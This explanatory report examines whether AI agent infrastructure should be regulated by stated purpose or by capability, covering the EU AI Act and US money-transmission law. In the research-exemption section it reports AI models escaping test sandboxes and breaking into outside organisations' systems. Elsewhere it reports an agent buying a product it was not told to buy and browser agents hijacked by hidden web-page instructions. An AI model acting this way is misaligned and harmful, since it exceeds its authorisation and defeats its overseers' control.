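# Regulating AI Agent Infrastructure by What It Enables or by Its Stated Purpose

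## What agent infrastructure is, and two ways to write rules for it

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model pursues a goal over several steps, using software tools to act on other systems. For example, an agent can book and pay for a hotel room that a chatbot could only recommend. Agent infrastructure is the shared software that agents use to do this. It consists of the platforms that run agents, the interfaces that let a model send an email or make a payment, the stores for passwords and access keys, and the control software that connects them.

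Most of this software is general-purpose, so a provider can sell the same product as a travel assistant one day and a recruitment assistant the next without changing what it lets an agent do. Whether the provider's legal duties change depends on whether the law bases them on the product's stated purpose or on what the product can do. Regulators and courts already have experience with both approaches in financial services, export control, copyright and the regulation of online platforms.

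The terms are not yet settled. A workshop report from CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes current agents as a large language model plus "scaffolding", the software that links the model to a browser, a code interpreter or other tools. Hu (2026), in *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses*, compared 70 publicly available projects and found that their makers describe this layer in different ways, as a framework, a platform, a runtime or a product. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, use "agent infrastructure" in a narrower sense, to mean only systems outside the agent that shape its dealings with others, such as identity schemes for agents or ways to undo an agent's actions. They exclude whatever an agent needs merely to run. A broader meaning that includes the software that runs an agent suits the legal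 question better, because that software also determines much of what the agent can do.

### From a request to a completed action

Suppose a user asks an *agent platform* to book a hotel in Lisbon for two nights in March, for at most $400, and email the confirmation to a colleague. The platform is the product the user signs in to, interacts with and pays for. Behind it, an *orchestration layer* runs the agent's loop. It combines the request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends all of it to the *model*.

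The model outputs a short structured message that names one tool (hotel search) and fills in the values (Lisbon, two nights, $400). The orchestration layer checks this message against the current permissions, then passes it on, since the model can't contact the hotel directly. The tool returns a list of hotels, the model proposes the next call, and this repeats until the payment and the email have gone through.

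*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) builds on this division of labour by treating the model's output as a proposal, which separate software then checks and carries out. It compares a tool to a system call, the request an ordinary program makes to the operating system to open a file or start a process. A permission can specify the tool, the resources it may touch, the range of values, a time window and whether a human must approve. For the Lisbon trip, a permission might allow one payment of up to $400 within the next hour, after the user clicks "yes".

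A model calls each tool through a *tool API*, an interface to an outside function. Platforms once needed a custom connection for every service, but the Model Context Protocol (MCP) replaces many of these with a common format. According to WorkOS's *Everything your team needs to know about MCP in 2026*, the AI company Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024 and donated it to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025.

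Under the protocol, the platform's connector, or client, requests a list of tools from a server. The server returns each tool's name, description and input format; a weather tool, for instance, requires a location. The model selects a tool, the client sends the call, and the server returns the result. The specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), allows the list to change over time and to vary with the caller's authorization, so one server can offer some users a search function and others a payment function as well. It recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to refuse a call. Most of the control belongs to the "host", the application that contains the client. In the Model Context Protocol's architecture, the host manages permissions, enforces consent requirements and handles the user's authorization decisions.

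The hotel requires a login or payment details to take a booking, so part of the system, the *credential store*, must also hold a password, an access token or a card number. This creates a risk, because a tool server often uses its own credentials on behalf of many callers. The Agentic AI Foundation likens this to the "confused deputy" of computer security, a program with broad authority that someone with less authority can trick into acting for them. It advises checking on every call that the caller owns the basket or booking in question, giving the server's token only the access its tools need, and separating the paths for reading and writing. For example, a token that can only read hotel prices cannot be used to spend money, whatever the model writes.

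Several companies usually supply these parts. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documents 30 prominent agent products at the end of 2025. Almost all relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. The firm that sells the product typically builds the orchestration layer, and 23 of the 30 products were fully closed source. Twenty supported the Model Context Protocol (MCP), whose maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main development kits when they announced their July 2026 release (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Tool servers often come from the businesses whose services agents use, such as the design company Figma, and cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services and Cloudflare offer hosting for them.

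Control is split much more for some agents than for others. OpenAI makes both the model and the surrounding software for its ChatGPT Agent, and can see how people use it. HubSpot, which sells customer-management software, runs the orchestration for its Breeze agents, but OpenAI supplies the models and HubSpot's business customers configure the agents. A customer can set an agent to start automatically when a record changes and run without approval. As Staufer and colleagues point out, HubSpot cannot anticipate every setting in which customers will use such an agent, and the customers cannot inspect the model. Any law that places duties on "the provider" therefore has to specify which of these companies it means.

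### One platform under two descriptions

A platform might give an agent a web browser with logged-in sessions, an email account, code execution with network access, a file store and a payment card with a $500 limit per purchase. The agent could also start sub-agents to do parts of the work. The provider could sell this platform as a travel assistant on Monday and as a recruitment assistant on Tuesday without changing the code.

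Either product would work with the listed features. A traveller's agent compares fares, pays for one and emails the itinerary. A recruiter's agent reads applications in the inbox, looks up the candidates, ranks them with a short program, pays for another job advertisement and writes to the people it has turned down. The list of features is also realistic. ChatGPT Agent works in a hosted virtual computer with a browser and a terminal, though with limited network access, and needs the user's approval for sensitive steps such as checkout.

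Engineers already treat this kind of reuse as normal. Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, describes an agent that manages the power systems of a fleet of electric vehicles. When an overheating alert arrives, a planner drafts an explanation, a router prepares the tool calls, and a gateway validates them and runs a simulation. A supervising component then authorises a reversible cut in power. Nowaczyk adds that the same design would serve data centres, industrial robots or clinical decision support with different tools and adjusted policies. The example platform needs even fewer changes, because a browser and an email account are useful in nearly every trade. Hu's comparison of the 70 projects also found that the use case did not determine how complex the software was, so a regulator who knows only that a product is "for travel" knows rather little about what is inside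 it.

### Six things a rule can depend on

The change from Monday to Tuesday looks different depending on which fact about the platform a legislator has chosen.

| Object of the rule | Meaning | Monday to Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Description | What the provider calls the product | Changes at once |
| Intended purpose | The use for which the provider says the product is meant, as its instructions, marketing and technical documents show | Changes once the provider has rewritten those documents |
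| Actual use | What customers do with the product | Changes only when customers do something new |
| Economic function | The role the product plays in dealings between people, such as moving money for others or screening applicants for an employer | May change, depending on customers and contracts |
| Technical capability | What the software can do when someone supplies the necessary access | Stays the same |
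| Affordance | An action that the product makes possible for a given user or agent, with the permissions it actually has | Stays the same for the same account |

A system's description and its intended purpose are similar, and the provider largely controls both, but intended purpose is judged on more evidence. Changing the system's name on the website changes its description, but its purpose stays the same if the manual still explains how to rank job applicants. The EU's AI Act defines intended purpose in roughly this way, based on the provider's documentation.

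Actual use is what the customer does with the product. A recruiter could buy the travel assistant and use it to sort job applications, against the provider's wishes or without its knowledge. Economic function is what other people rely on the product to do. If an employer hands the first round of selection to the platform, the platform functions as a screening service, even if the contract describes it as a productivity tool. Establishing economic function requires some knowledge of how customers use the product, but one unusual customer would probably not be enough evidence.

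Capability and affordance are the two terms people most often confuse. The code that can fill in a payment form is a capability. It becomes an affordance when a particular agent has a card and permission to use it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar point about models, which can use an external service to execute an operation they could otherwise only describe, with no change to their parameters. Affordances can also grow without any change to the code. If a traveller uses the example platform on Monday and a recruiter connects it to a database of applicants on Tuesday, the recruiter's agent can do things the traveller's agent could not, even though the provider has changed only the advertisement.

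The psychologist James Gibson coined the word "affordance" in the 1960s for what an environment offers an animal, for good or ill. A ledge one metre high, for example, offers a way up to an adult but not to a crawling infant. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman brought the term into design in 1988 and applied it to the actions a user can readily perceive. Gibson's broader sense is more useful for agents, because an agent with a browser and a code interpreter may find actions that no menu displays.

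Writers on AI governance use the term "affordance" in different ways. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes affordances from permissions. A system may have the access to read a social media site, for example, but lack permission to post there. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) uses "capabilities" for the actions an agent can carry out with its tools and "affordances" for the system's components and design, which is nearly the reverse of the usage in the table. According to CSET's account of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, affordances are also among the sources of risk that model providers must examine. A statute that used the word would need to define it, and the definition should probably include permissions. An agent that lacks permission to post cannot post, and a test that ignored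 permissions would treat it as if it could.

Regulators must also decide where one category ends and the next begins. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) separates two sets of systems only where a technical difference affects something of public value, such as whether a citizen can contest a decision or an auditor can inspect its logic. Regulators who applied this approach to agents would ignore most differences in code and consider only a few, such as whether an agent can spend money without a human's approval.

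### Purpose-based and mechanism-based rules

A *purpose-based rule* applies to products based on what they are meant, designed or marketed for, such as a law covering "software intended for selecting job applicants." A *mechanism-based rule* applies to products based on what they can do or how they work, whatever their providers call them, such as a law covering "software that can make payments without human approval." *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) contains an early draft of a mechanism-based rule that would cover robots that can perceive their physical environment through sensors and manipulate it through effectors.

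Most real laws mix the two approaches. Export controls combine performance limits for chips with restrictions on what the buyer may do with them. Even advice that focuses on affordances is hard to apply without considering purpose. The first question in *The Loss of Control Playbook* about any affordance is whether the intended task requires it, and nobody can answer that for a payment card without knowing what the agent is supposed to do.

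The case for regulating by purpose is that harm depends heavily on use. A recruitment agent can shut people out of work, including people who never chose to deal with it, so it makes sense to require testing for discrimination. The same duty would be wasted on an agent that books hotels. A rule that applied to any agent with a browser and an email account would cover both, along with a large share of the agents on the market and many tools that have never hurt anyone. More tools do not always mean more danger, either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that additional resources can improve monitoring and recovery. On this view, a duty should apply when someone decides to put a general tool to a risky use.

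Supporters of mechanism-based rules reply that such a decision is easy to disguise, because the provider writes the description and can change it with very little effort. Removing the payment card is harder because the provider would lose customers. Staufer and colleagues faced a smaller version of this problem when they chose products for their index. They admitted agents that could perform general-purpose tasks "regardless of how they are advertised". They therefore included Claude Code, which Anthropic advertises for programming but which can do many other tasks through code.

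Some harms have little to do with purpose. The *Playbook* recounts how OpenAI's agent Operator bought a product after its user had told it only to find the cheapest option. Security researchers have shown that instructions hidden in a web page can take over a browser agent, whether it is looking for flights or job candidates. A mechanism-based rule also need not treat every tool alike. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* proposes stricter controls for agents that can take more consequential actions and lighter controls for the rest.

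A provider that cannot avoid a rule by changing how it describes its product may still avoid it by making a small change to the product. If a rule applied to agents that can spend $500 or more at a time, it would cover the example platform on both Monday and Tuesday, but setting a card limit of $499 on Wednesday would exempt the platform.

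## The EU AI Act: rules that depend on intended purpose

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its strictest rules for AI systems depend on the system's intended purpose. A travel assistant and a recruitment assistant with identical code can be subject to very different requirements. The Act also uses criteria other than purpose. Its rules for the most powerful AI models depend largely on how much computation went into training them, and in July 2026 the EU added a ban that can apply because a product lacks safeguards. The Act exempts research and testing, but this exemption became controversial in 2026 after agents being tested entered real companies' systems.

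The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and also counts as an AI system because it usually has some kind of interface. The rules for general-purpose models and the rules for AI systems can therefore both apply to it. The Commission, which shares enforcement of the Act with national authorities, describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

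### The high-risk test

The Act's heaviest duties for AI systems apply to those it classifies as "high-risk". To determine whether a system is high-risk, a provider starts with the system's intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines as the use for which the provider intends it, including the specific context and conditions of use. The evidence for this purpose is the provider's instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation. An authority does not have to work out the provider's private intentions or run the software.

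The provider then compares that purpose with Article 6, which sets out two ways a system can be classed as high-risk. Article 6(1) concerns products that already have EU safety rules, such as lifts and toys. It applies if the AI is the product or a safety component of it, and those rules require an outside body to assess the product. Article 6(2), which matters more for agents, covers the uses listed in Annex III, including education, employment, credit, policing and migration. The employment entry includes systems intended for placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications or evaluating candidates.

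A system with a listed use can still avoid the high-risk class under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow procedural task. A tool that renames the CV files in a recruiter's folder might qualify for this exemption. A system that profiles people can't use it, so an agent that scores candidates on their likely performance would remain high-risk. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before launch and register the system in an EU database.

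Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data for bias, keep technical documentation and logs, and make human oversight possible. These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for systems under Article 6(1), mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

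The Act also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which Article 3(13) defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Interaction with other AI systems is important for agents because they may take instructions from one another. The provider of a high-risk system must assess the risks of such misuse as well as those of intended use.

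As the Act is worded, though, foreseeable misuse matters only once a system is already high-risk. If a company sells a travel assistant knowing that some customers will use it to rank job applicants, that knowledge alone does not make the product a recruitment system under Article 3(12).

### A concept from product safety law

LexisNexis' *EU AI Act and GPAI* (2025) traces "intended purpose" to EU product safety law. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) notes that the AI Act takes the same general approach by treating AI as a product. Under product law, a manufacturer states what its product is for, shows that the product is safe for that use, and is responsible for the statement. A ladder's manufacturer, for example, has to test it for climbing but not for use as a bridge between two roofs.

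EU courts have given weight to a manufacturer's stated purpose even when the product could clearly do more. In *Brain Products* (2012), the Court of Justice considered a device that recorded electrical activity in the human brain. Its maker, BioSemi, said the device was not for medical use. A competitor argued that it was still a medical device and needed certification as one. The Court held that equipment for investigating a process in the body is a medical device only if the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose.

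This approach works well for products with a few stable uses, because their design usually confirms the provider's description. But LexisNexis observes that the concept of intended purpose "sits awkwardly" with general-purpose AI products such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, which have no single aim. Customers decide how to use them after the sale, often by typing one sentence, and the provider could not list all the uses.

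Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act* recounts that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, and other groups warned in August 2021 that the draft Act had no provision for AI that cut across its high-risk categories. That November, the Slovenian presidency of the EU Council suggested that general-purpose AI might need separate treatment. The final Act included separate rules for general-purpose models, but it kept the high-risk test for systems, which leaves open what the intended purpose of a general-purpose product is.

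### The draft guidelines of May 2026

The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) repeat the legal definition of intended purpose and the distinction between intended purpose and foreseeable misuse (paragraph 10). Under paragraph 11, providers should describe the system's functions and envisaged uses unambiguously, and cover each context if there are several. Under paragraph 13, providers first classify their own systems, supervised by national market surveillance authorities.

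Paragraph 12 deals with systems that have many purposes. If a provider presents such a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its uses or exclude the high-risk ones, the Commission would treat the high-risk uses as part of its intended purpose, making the system high-risk. This applies in particular where those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do.

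A provider cannot rely on an exclusion in its terms of service if its other material promotes the excluded use. Limits on use have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's documents. The table applies these rules to a general office assistant that an employer uses to screen CVs.

| The provider's materials | Result under the draft | Who has the provider's duties |
|---|---|---|
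| They name recruitment as a use | High-risk | The original provider |
| They offer help with "any task" and set no consistent limits | High-risk | The original provider |
| The terms of service ban recruitment, but the website shows the assistant ranking CVs | High-risk | The original provider |
| Every document clearly excludes recruitment, and no example contradicts this | Not high-risk on account of recruitment | Possibly the employer, under Article 25 |

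These guidelines are still in draft, and the Commission's page for them, dated 19 May 2026, has only the consultation version. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission has said it will adopt the final text by the end of 2026. The final guidelines will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But Secure Privacy expects authorities to start from the Commission's reading, so a provider that disagrees will need a well-documented case.

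### How close this comes to a capability test

Paragraph 12 of the draft would change what happens when a provider says nothing about a risky use. Under a strict purpose test, a provider that never mentions recruitment does not have a recruitment product. The draft would treat an agent advertised for every kind of office work as a recruitment product unless the provider properly excludes that use. An authority applying the paragraph would also have to assess the software's capabilities, specifically whether it can read applications and compare candidates.

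Capability helps to set the default classification, but the provider's description can still override it. A provider can leave the high-risk class by rewriting its manual, contracts, sales slides and examples, without removing the browser, the inbox, the ranking code or any other function. This is harder than adding one line to the terms of service, because the provider has to stop seeking customers who want the excluded use. A provider that markets the same software only as a travel assistant may not have to do even that much, since paragraph 12 is about systems presented as broadly applicable.

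Even going this far is open to a legal objection. Article 3(12) refers to the use the provider intends, while Article 3(13) puts foreseeable uses outside that purpose in a separate category. The draft seems to blur the two by using foreseeability to help decide what the provider intended. The Commission could reply that a company offering help with "any task" has already specified recruitment along with everything else, and that foreseeability only narrows the list to realistic uses. That reply is fairly convincing for a product advertised as able to do anything, but weaker for one whose documentation is merely vague.

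Article 25 raises a related difficulty. It covers people who make a general-purpose system high-risk by changing its intended purpose. If most general-purpose systems were high-risk from the start, this provision would rarely apply. It would still cover systems whose providers had set consistent limits, so the two texts are compatible, but legislators evidently expected many general-purpose systems to begin outside the high-risk class.

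The practical objection is the cost of compliance. The provider of a general agent platform could have to meet the high-risk requirements for hiring, credit, education and border control at once, each involving different data and different ways to fail. Most companies would probably instead exclude every use in Annex III, as consistently as the guidelines demand, and leave customers to take the risk. If so, paragraph 12 would mainly lead to better-drafted exclusions, which would not make the software safer. They would still have some value, because a clear warning may deter an employer who would have ignored a clause in the small print.

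The July amendments moved Article 6(1) partly in the opposite direction. They clarify that a component has a safety function only if the provider's intended purpose for it is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. AI that only improves convenience or efficiency does not ordinarily count as a safety component. But AI whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component whatever its intended purpose. Software that sends lifts to busy floors to save time would ordinarily fall outside the definition, but it would be a safety component if a malfunction could injure a passenger.

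### When a customer changes the purpose

A company that buys an AI system and uses it in its work is a "deployer" under the Act and has lighter duties than the provider. Under Article 25(1), it takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Article 25(1)(c), which covers the change of purpose, expressly includes general-purpose systems.

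A company can make this change without any programming. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* gives the example of a company whose staff use Copilot to screen CVs although Microsoft's acceptable-use policy forbids it. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, calls the provision a potential "massive time bomb" because companies could become providers of high-risk systems without realising it.

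It is unclear whether one employee's misuse is enough to make the employer the provider. Intended purpose depends on what the original provider has specified, so the employee has arguably misused the product without changing its purpose. On this view, the employer would become the provider only if it adopted the new use more deliberately, for example by writing its own instructions for CV screening and giving the tool to its recruiters. The opposing view is that this reading is too narrow because it would leave a high-risk use with no responsible provider. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which should address the question.

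The original provider has a strong reason to exclude high-risk uses. Once a customer takes over as provider, the original provider no longer counts as the provider of that system, but it must normally help the customer with documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. It has no such duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. An employer could therefore have to prove the safety of a model it cannot inspect, without any right under this provision to the developer's help. This would be a serious problem for a business that uses HubSpot's Breeze agents, which run on OpenAI's models.

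Article 25(4) comes closest to regulating agent infrastructure directly. A company that supplies tools, services or components for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. The supplier of a tool API can therefore have duties even if its software is not AI. For instance, a server that only looks up hotel prices probably does not meet the Act's definition of an AI system, which requires the system to infer how to generate its outputs.

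The supplier's duty still depends on the purpose of someone else's product. The supplier of an email connector needs such an agreement if the connector is part of a recruitment agent, but not if it is part of a travel agent with the same permissions. Suppliers that publish their tools under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the tools are general-purpose models.

### General-purpose models with systemic risk

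The Act's mechanism-based part applies to models, starting with the broad class of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's summary of the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model probably belongs in this class if it can generate language, images or video and its developer used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on numbers with a decimal point) to train it. A model above that compute threshold can still fall outside the class if its developer trained it only for a narrow task, such as playing chess.

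A much smaller group of models has "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities or reach could cause serious harm across the EU. Article 51 presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a hundred times the figure for the broad class. The provider must notify the Commission and may argue that its model is an exception. Unless the Commission agrees, the provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

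The amount of computation used to train a model does not depend on how the model is advertised, but as a test for agents it leaves out a lot. It does not change when a platform gives the model a payment card, a browser or the power to start other agents, so the figure is the same whether the model is permitted only to read web pages or to spend a company's money. A developer might also use better training methods to match a larger model's capabilities with less computation, and stay below the threshold.

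The Act partly makes up for this through Article 51(1)(b), which lets the European Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria in Annex XIII include the model's size, data, number of users, level of autonomy and access to tools. The Commission says that autonomy and tool use can be decisive in these decisions. Providers of models already in the tier must consider agentic use when they manage risk.

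The tools criterion is the closest the Act comes to a rule about affordances, but it places the duty on the model's provider, even though the tools often belong to the platform. A model developer can examine the tools in its own agent, but it may know little about the accounts and permissions its customers add later. A company that builds a powerful orchestration layer around another firm's model does not acquire systemic-risk duties simply by adding tools. Its product is an AI system, so its duties again depend on the purpose for which it sells that system.

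Who supervises an AI system also depends on who developed it and its underlying model. With some exceptions, the July amendments give the Commission's AI Office exclusive authority over AI systems built on general-purpose models when the same company or group developed both. The AI Office would ordinarily supervise OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, while national authorities would ordinarily supervise an independent company's agent platform that uses an OpenAI model, even if it offered users the same actions.

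### The ban on tools for non-consensual intimate images

Article 5 of the Act prohibits some AI practices outright. In July 2026 the EU added to the list AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The legislators had in mind "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude pictures from ordinary photographs. They had to decide how to treat general image generators that can produce the same pictures but nobody advertises for that purpose.

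The new Article 5(1a) covers both kinds of product. A provider may not put a system on the EU market if its intended purpose is to produce such material. The ban also applies if the system's design, training, capabilities or user-facing functions make such material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent that outcome and to correct observed or reported misuse.

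The capability itself remains lawful. According to recital 12, which explains the ban, the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate or manipulate images. Providers can comply by filtering training data, training the model to refuse, checking its outputs, detecting abuse and acting on reports. The safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the outcome or make it sufficiently less likely. What counts as reasonable also depends on how much control the provider has. For example, a company that runs an image generator on its own website has ways to watch for misuse that a developer lacks after releasing a model for anyone to download.

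Unlike a provider, a deployer breaks the ban only by using a system *for the purpose* of making the prohibited material. Someone who uses a poorly protected image editor to retouch holiday photographs has not broken the ban, even if the editor's provider has.

A provider cannot avoid this ban by renaming a product or excluding the forbidden use in its terms of service; it has to change the product, or at least the controls around it. A similar rule could work for some agent risks. For example, a legislator could require approval steps on any platform whose tools foreseeably and reproducibly lead to unauthorised purchases. Intimate images were an easier case, though, because the EU could identify an output that is almost always wrongful. A ranked list of job applicants may be lawful and useful, or discriminatory, and an authority cannot tell which just from knowing that a system can produce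 it. Someone must also keep updating what counts as "reasonable and adequate" as attacks and defences change.

### Research and testing

Two exemptions can take even a very capable agent out of the Act's scope. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, so it depends explicitly on purpose. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development activity before a system or model goes on the market or into service. This exemption depends on the stage of development but also on purpose, because it does not cover "testing in real-world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation.

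The boundaries of the AI Act's research exemptions are uncertain even when no agent is involved. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, which deals with medical AI, describes how a developer might exploit them, for instance by adding live data to a simulated environment. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) raises the opposite concern, that the exemptions do not fit much of what AI researchers do and could leave them with unexpected duties.

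Two incidents in the summer of 2026 tested the exemption in a way legislators had not planned for. In July, some OpenAI models escaped the environment where the company was testing their cybersecurity skills and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, quoted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), a research model available only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and entered the systems of three outside organisations.

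Scannell argues that the Act does not apply, since he considers it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent went into service by escaping during development (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026, citing Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The European Commission's *Article 3* text supports him with its definition, under which putting a system into service means supplying it "for its intended purpose", either to a deployer for first use or for the provider's own use in the EU. Neither company supplied its agent to Hugging Face or the other victims, and breaking into them was not its intended purpose. The exception for real-world testing does not obviously help the Commission either, since the developers meant to run a simulation. Models used only for research before their release also fall outside the Act's definition of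 a general-purpose model.

A Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, also reports an argument from people familiar with the matter that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

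Andrš argues that a model can fall within the Act's scope even if its developer never releases it. Recital 97 gives this view some support, because it excludes a company's purely internal uses of its own model only if they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Article 2(8) exempts testing only before release, so that exemption is even weaker for a model that a company already sells.

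Scannell's reading fits the wording of Article 2(8) better for a model that has never been released. The article makes no exception for tests that go wrong, and it does not mention the effects in the market that the Commission emphasizes. The Commission's position is stronger for models already for sale, because their providers have a continuing duty to assess and reduce systemic risk. No court has yet decided between these positions.

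The same uncertainty affects incident reporting. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argue that the Act required a report in that case but may not in future ones. Whether a regulator learns of a similar escape could therefore depend on how it happened.

The AI Office gained the power to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. By mid-October it had sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first requests to leading model providers covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out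 of. The answer depends on network connections and access controls, regardless of what the developer calls the exercise.

As of 6 December 2026 the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, reports that it could open them in December or January and that fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was still assessing the two companies' replies.

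## Money transmission: who controls the funds

US law places duties on businesses that move other people's money, and a business cannot escape them by describing itself as something else. For companies that handle cryptocurrency, whether these duties apply often depends on who controls the funds. This control test is one kind of mechanism-based rule. It works well for a company that holds its customers' money, but it is much harder to apply to software that runs without an operator. A court of appeals, a trial judge and a jury have all struggled with one such program, Tornado Cash.

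### What a money transmitter is

A money transmitter accepts money, or something that substitutes for money, from one person and sends it to another person or place. At Western Union, for instance, a customer hands over cash in Chicago and a relative collects it in Manila. The federal definition covers transmission by any means, so it applies to cryptocurrency as well as cash.

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, administers the main duties under the Bank Secrecy Act. A money transmitter must register with FinCEN, run an anti-money-laundering programme, report suspicious transactions and keep records of transfers. Most states also require a licence. These requirements are written for a business that deals with its customers and can turn them away.

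The definition excludes some businesses that only help with a transfer. A phone company that carries a transmitter's messages is not itself a transmitter, nor is a business that moves money only as an integral part of selling something else.

Section 1960 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. A business counts as unlicensed if it lacks a required state licence (branch A), has not registered with FinCEN (branch B), or transmits funds that the defendant knows are criminal proceeds or are intended to support a crime (branch C). Branch C can apply even to a business that is licensed and registered.

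### FinCEN's 2019 guidance

In May 2019 FinCEN published guidance on how its existing rules apply to virtual currencies. FinCEN describes a series of business models and warns that the label on a business "will not determine the regulatory application". The rules apply the same way to any company whose key facts match one of the models, whatever it calls itself, and may apply differently to a company that uses a model's name but works another way.

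The part on wallets contains the control test. A cryptocurrency wallet stores keys, the secret codes that let someone spend the coins. To decide whether a wallet company is a money transmitter, FinCEN asks four questions:

1. Who owns the value?
2. Where is the value stored?
3. Does the owner deal directly with the payment system?
4. Does the intermediary have total independent control over the value?

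In a *hosted* wallet, the customer owns the coins, but the company stores them and carries out the customer's instructions, and it is a money transmitter. Its contract may forbid it to move the coins without an instruction, but it has the keys and could still do so. An agent platform with a stored payment card would be in a partly similar position. In an *unhosted* wallet, the keys are on the customer's phone and the customer deals directly with the payment network, and the company that wrote the app is not a money transmitter.

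FinCEN also considers a wallet that needs two keys, one from the customer and one from the company. A company that only adds its key is not a transmitter, because it cannot spend the coins alone. The customer owns the coins in all three arrangements, so the result depends on the other questions, especially the last.

The guidance makes a similar distinction for tools that hide where money came from. An anonymizing *service* accepts coins from customers and sends coins on in a way that prevents tracing, which makes it a money transmitter. A supplier of anonymizing *software* is not one, because FinCEN regards supplying tools as trade rather than money transmission. Both have the same purpose, so a purpose-based rule would probably treat them alike.

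FinCEN compares applications that run on many computers with no central administrator to cryptocurrency kiosks, which exchange cash for coins. A kiosk's owner is not exempt from the rules just because the machine does the work. Likewise, if an application accepts and transmits value, the rules can apply to the application, its owners or operators, or both. A developer does not become a transmitter merely by creating the application, even one meant for financial use, but may become one by using it to transmit money for others. A kiosk always has an owner, though, and the guidance has much less on programs that their makers have released and can no longer change.

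### How Tornado Cash differs from a custodian

A custodian, such as a cryptocurrency exchange, holds the keys to its customers' coins. Its staff can freeze an account, obey a court order, correct an error or steal the money.

Tornado Cash, which appeared in 2019, uses smart contracts instead. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a public record of transactions that many computers maintain together. It can receive coins and pay them out when someone meets its conditions, without an employee's approval. Many users deposit coins into the same contract, or pool, and each receives a secret note. The holder of a note can later withdraw the same amount to a new address. A cryptographic technique called a zero-knowledge proof shows that the note is valid without revealing which deposit it came from. Anyone can see the deposits and withdrawals, but it is hard to match them.

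This kind of program, known as a mixer, has both lawful and criminal users. Blockchain records are public, so a person who donates from an ordinary address may expose the rest of their finances. The law firm Foley cites people sending help to Ukrainians under siege as an example of legitimate users. Thieves use mixers to make stolen funds harder to trace.

The pool keeps users' money together, as a bank or exchange does, but nobody has a key that controls all of it. Sidley's *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2024) explains that the developers irreversibly made the pool contracts "immutable" in 2020, after which no one could alter, remove or control them.

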